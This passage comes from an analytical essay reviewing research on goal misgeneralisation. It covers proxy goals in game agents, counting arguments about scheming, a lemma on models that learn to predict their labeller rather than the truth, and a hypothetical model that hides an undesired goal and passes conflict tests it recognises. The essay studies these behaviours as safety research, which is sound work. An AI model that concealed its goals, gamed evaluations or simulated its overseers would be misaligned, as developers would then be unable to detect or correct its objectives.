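Each of these views can account for agents mostly going right, so that result doesn't favour any of them. Three changes to the experiment would be more informative. Enlarging the coin would make it easier to detect without changing either rule, so if agents then pursued the coin instead of going right, that would support ease of extraction over simplicity. Training agents on randomly placed coins before the ambiguous levels would test the influence of earlier training. Repeating the training with hundreds of random seeds would show how much chance matters.

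CoinRun also gives the proxy an advantage that it lacks in most classification experiments. The agent starts at the left, so it can reach the coin by moving right at nearly every step and using the picture only to avoid obstacles. A classifier can't do well by always giving the same answer when the labels are equally common. The agent may therefore have learned to go right because doing so requires no cue for direction, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about which of several cues a network comes to rely on.

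Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds. When they tested the agents on levels with coins in other places, the average reward was nearly the same whether the coin was visible or not. This suggests that the agents reached the coin only by accident, although one agent could have looked for it without changing the average much.

### Why proxies may often win

A general reason to expect proxies, given in a 2022 forum argument, is that a goal specified by fewer parameters leaves more of them free. In a space of three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to reach the surface. Suppose, for illustration, that each fixed parameter must lie within a window covering 1% of its range. Each additional fixed parameter then makes the region of solutions 100 times smaller, so a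 goal that fixes ten more parameters than its rival would have a region $10^{20}$ times smaller.

The argument depends on how many parameters each goal takes, which nobody has counted. Its main example also favours the proxy, because it compares "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", which contains the first goal and so has to be longer. It is less obvious whether "go to the end" takes fewer parameters than "go to the coin", which does not contain it.

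A reply to the argument was to look at the order in which a network learns things and at which behaviours get the largest gradients when the initial weights are small. The linear two-cue calculation in the section on ease of extraction supports this reply, because gradient descent favoured the larger cue more strongly than random sampling did. Both approaches can favour a simple proxy, but only the reply explains why the size of a cue or the choice of optimiser should matter so much.

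In a monster game used in experiments by Shah and colleagues, the intended goal was to collect shields only while monsters were around. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps behaved in a way that fell between this goal and the proxy of always preferring shields. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had encountered worlds without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

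In another game, an agent earned reward for chopping trees on a grid that held up to ten. With $n$ trees left, the chance that a new one appeared at each step was

$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

This is about 26% with seven trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to stop chopping when trees are scarce. The agent learned continuously, without separate episodes, in 256 copies of the environment. At first it was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping earned more reward. Once it was good enough to clear most of the copies of trees, it earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees mostly alone when six or fewer remained and to chop readily at seven or more. The paper describes one run in detail and reports the same pattern with other seeds.

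The agent moved from a simple behaviour to a more complex one, which fits the idea that networks learn simple behaviours first. But it changed only after indiscriminate chopping was no longer rewarding, so the result doesn't show that an agent will adopt a simple goal over a complex one when both earn equal reward.

A language model showed a similar pattern without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked dialogues about expressions with two unknowns, such as $x+y-3$. In each dialogue, the computer asked for both values before answering. When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher usually asked the right number of questions. But when given $6+2$, which has no unknowns, it first asked "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all values were known.

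In all three cases, the proxy is the intended goal without one of its conditions, shown here in parentheses: collect shields (while there are monsters), chop trees (while there are plenty), ask a question (if a value is missing). Dropping a condition makes a rule shorter by most measures, and loses no reward if training never tests the condition. This is the best reason to expect proxies to be simpler than intended goals. But the researchers designed these tasks to produce the failure, so they cannot show how often it happens elsewhere.

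Other aspects of training can also make a network more likely to rely on a proxy. The agent that followed its partner between coloured spheres was also trained to predict the partner's relative position. The agent earned no reward for following, but the prediction objective probably made the partner's position easy to extract. The agent had not been designed to show goal misgeneralisation, so its failure is better evidence than the others that the problem can arise unintentionally.

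### Why the intended goal may win instead

The same views predict that a network will learn the intended goal when that goal has the cue that is easier to extract. A network trained with SGD followed the handwritten digit more often than the single pixel that also predicted the label, and T5 learned the intended grammatical rule from ambiguous data when that rule was easier to extract. If designers want an agent to reach a large, bright object and the proxy is a faint mark beside it, ease of extraction favours the intended goal.

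A pretrained model may also start with a good representation of the intended goal. In the dispatcher experiments, the largest model mostly followed the Charter after training on documents about it, even though the fine-tuning examples were all ambiguous. A pretrained model may only need to connect something it already recognises, such as a coin, to its actions, while a model that starts with random weights must first learn to recognise it. Pretraining can also supply a proxy, as it did when the documents were about profit.

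Broad training also makes it less likely that a proxy earns full reward. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, although they could have learned to look only in the last fifth. In the cheese maze, however, agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Designers therefore can't assume that a little variety will be enough to prevent reliance on a proxy in another game.

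Varied training data also rule out only the proxies that fail on some of the examples. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. The user always met friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what the user prefers" earned the same approval. Even millions of varied requests from those years would have included none made during a pandemic. Every training set holds some features of the world constant, and a proxy that depends on one of them can remain perfectly predictive however varied the data are otherwise.

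### What counting goals can establish

Another argument for expecting unintended goals is based only on how many there are. Many goals are compatible with good behaviour in training, and few of them are intended, so training will probably produce an unintended one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise a version of this argument about *scheming*, where an AI system behaves well so that it can pursue hidden goals later.

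Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network trained to add four-digit numbers faces 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. If it sees 992 of the pairs in training, it can answer the rest in $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ ways, almost all of them nonsense. By the counting argument, the network should fail on new sums, but trained networks do generalise. Training can also reach bad solutions. They cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit the training data but fail on new data, and often found such networks close to the good ones in parameter space.

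They trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. Training does not make every possibility equally likely, so counting the possibilities gives little information about the result.

Critics replied in the comments under the essay that it should have counted parameter settings. Simple functions correspond to more parameter settings than complex ones, so a count of settings can predict that networks generalise. In this form, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. This answers the addition example, but it gives up the claim that unintended goals are likely just because there are more of them. One would have to show that proxies correspond to more parameter settings than the intended goal does. That argument is the view based on the number of solutions, which relies on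 unproven steps about the bias of the parameter-function map and the behaviour of gradient descent.

A small example from Shah and colleagues makes it possible to see how much a count depends on the space in which one counts. An assistant learns a traveller's preferences from two past bookings. It gives each flight a score, which is a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. It then searches for weights under which the traveller's choices scored highest. In both bookings she took a non-stop night flight. With $c$, $s$ and $n$ for the weights on cost, stops and night, the bookings require only that

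$$s\le 3c,\qquad s\le n-c,\qquad s\le n+c$$

The traveller dislikes all three properties, with weights of $(-1,-5,-3)$. But the weights $(1,-5,2)$ also fit, and an assistant with these weights would choose expensive night flights.

These figures are an illustration, not a published result. If all directions in the space of weights are equally likely, about 78% of those that fit the bookings favour higher prices. This share depends on the unit of price. The bookings list prices as numbers such as 7 and 4. Writing them as 70 and 40 raises the share to 83%, and writing them as 0.7 and 0.4 lowers it to 56%, even though the flights and the traveller's preferences are the same.

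*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the general point with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's end points at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. The post still treats counting arguments as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the counted space is from the way training works. That seems right. A count can show that the training data don't determine which goal a network learns, as it does for the flights, but it can't give the probability of a bad outcome without a model of training.

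The critique's addition example concerns new inputs of the same kind as the training data, where a network that relies on a proxy does perfectly well. Good performance on such inputs is therefore weak evidence about how a network will do on conflict tests. For example, the copies of BERT that did about equally well on ordinary sentences differed widely when subject and object changed places. Belrose and Pope also conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument that scheming is likely does not justify an estimate this low, and their positive evidence about the biases of training is brief.

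Belrose and Pope further argue that goals are only a way of describing behaviour, so there is no hidden fact about which goal training selected. Their example is a frog that snaps at flies. In its natural surroundings, "catch flies" and "catch small black dots" describe the same snaps. However, one could test which description predicts the frog's behaviour elsewhere, without appealing to hidden facts, by throwing small black pellets past it and seeing whether it snaps. Belrose and Pope say that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter, but those situations may not all occur in training.

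### Truth or the labeller's opinion

The code-checking example from the first section has a general form. If developers reward a model for answers that a human labeller marks as correct, and the labeller makes no mistakes in training, then "say what is true" and "say what the labeller would believe" earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues (June 2026) call a model that does the second an *evaluation simulator*.

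Their central lemma applies to any two goals. Let $U$ be the training objective, $\tilde U$ another objective, and $\mathcal S$ the set of conditions available in training. The lemma has three assumptions:

- Under every condition in $\mathcal S$, the two objectives have the same optimal policies.
- Under some other condition, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$.
- The training method may produce any agent that is optimal for $U$ throughout $\mathcal S$.

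It concludes that the method may produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ outside training. The proof starts with an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. By the first assumption, this agent is also optimal for $U$ throughout $\mathcal S$, so by the third assumption, the method may produce it. By the second assumption, the agent does very badly under the new condition.

The lemma shows that correct feedback and perfect performance in training do not rule out a wrong goal. It does not show how likely a wrong goal is, or that the evaluation simulator is more likely than the honest model. It also does not show that any real training method meets the third assumption, on which the result mostly depends. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two agents if it may produce either "for all the developers know". The assumption can therefore hold because developers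 know too little about their method, even if the method always produces the honest agent.

The abstract claims that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between capable agents. It would therefore not apply to a method known to reliably favour one of the two rules. Experiments on cue choice test whether training favours some rules in this way.

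If the labeller makes some predictable mistakes, a model that reports the truth no longer earns full reward, but one that predicts the labeller's answers does. Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect because the model can't predict them.

Real models are not fully capable, so they may not learn the labeller's predictable mistakes. The compression account gives a rough estimate of when they would. Suppose that 2% of the labels are wrong and that a rule for predicting the mistakes takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the truth, the same invented figure as before. If the model reports the truth, encoding the mistakes takes about 0.14 extra bits per label, so the labeller's rule gives the shorter total description after about 14,000 examples, about 280 of them mislabelled. With fewer examples, the account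 predicts that the model would report the truth.

When the labels contain no mistakes, the prediction depends on whether the truth or the labeller's opinion is easier for that particular model to learn. In general, the truth may be easier, because predicting the labeller requires knowing both the subject and the labeller's blind spots. For program code, the labeller's opinion may be easier, because it depends only on faults that an engineer would notice, while the truth may require tracing every step. Pretraining on human writing could favour either rule, because it contains both facts and common errors.

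Developers could try to measure in advance how easy each rule is to learn, as Lovering and colleagues did for grammatical cues. They would need questions that the labeller gets wrong and someone else can answer correctly. These questions would also be useful training data, because the two goals call for different answers to them. But the most important questions may be ones that no human can check, and measurements made on checkable questions might not apply to them.

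### Gaps between cues and goals

An agent can recognise an object without valuing it. A classifier that detects a cue but doesn't use it needs only a new last layer to start using it, whereas an agent has to connect what it detects to a long series of actions. Even a complete understanding of the environment wouldn't determine the agent's goal. The agent in the proof by Friedl and colleagues can have a correct model of how its world works and still pursue the wrong objective. The partner-following agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have used negative rewards to notice that it was visiting spheres in the wrong order, but it kept following its partner.

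An agent's behaviour also shapes its own training data, whereas a classifier sees the same images whatever it answers. This can help or hinder the agent in learning the intended goal. Agents in the monster game destroyed the monsters, and in episodes of 100 steps this gave them the experience they needed to learn when shields were useless. The tree-chopping agent destroyed the trees and with them most of its opportunities to learn. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of new growth to zero, the agent still cleared all the trees and could never recover. This difference depended on how the environment responded, so one could not have predicted it from the simplicity of the two behaviours or the ease of their cues.

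The largest gap in this evidence is that none of the experiments measures the goals of a frontier model. The dispatcher study tested models of up to 110 billion parameters, but it measured only which rule they followed in one invented task. The closest case in Shah and colleagues is InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. The researchers suggest that its training contained few harmful questions, so giving an informative answer earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded such answers. If so, the model learned what its training rewarded, and the fault was in the feedback.

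Conflict tests may also become less reliable as models become more capable. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe a hypothetical model that pursues an undesired goal but knows that its designers would penalise it for showing this. In training, it would behave like the intended model. If it could also recognise a conflict test, it could give the intended answer there too. They ask for research on how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice. One proposal in the longer paper is to vary, one at a time, features that stayed fixed in training and record what fraction lead to goal misgeneralisation.
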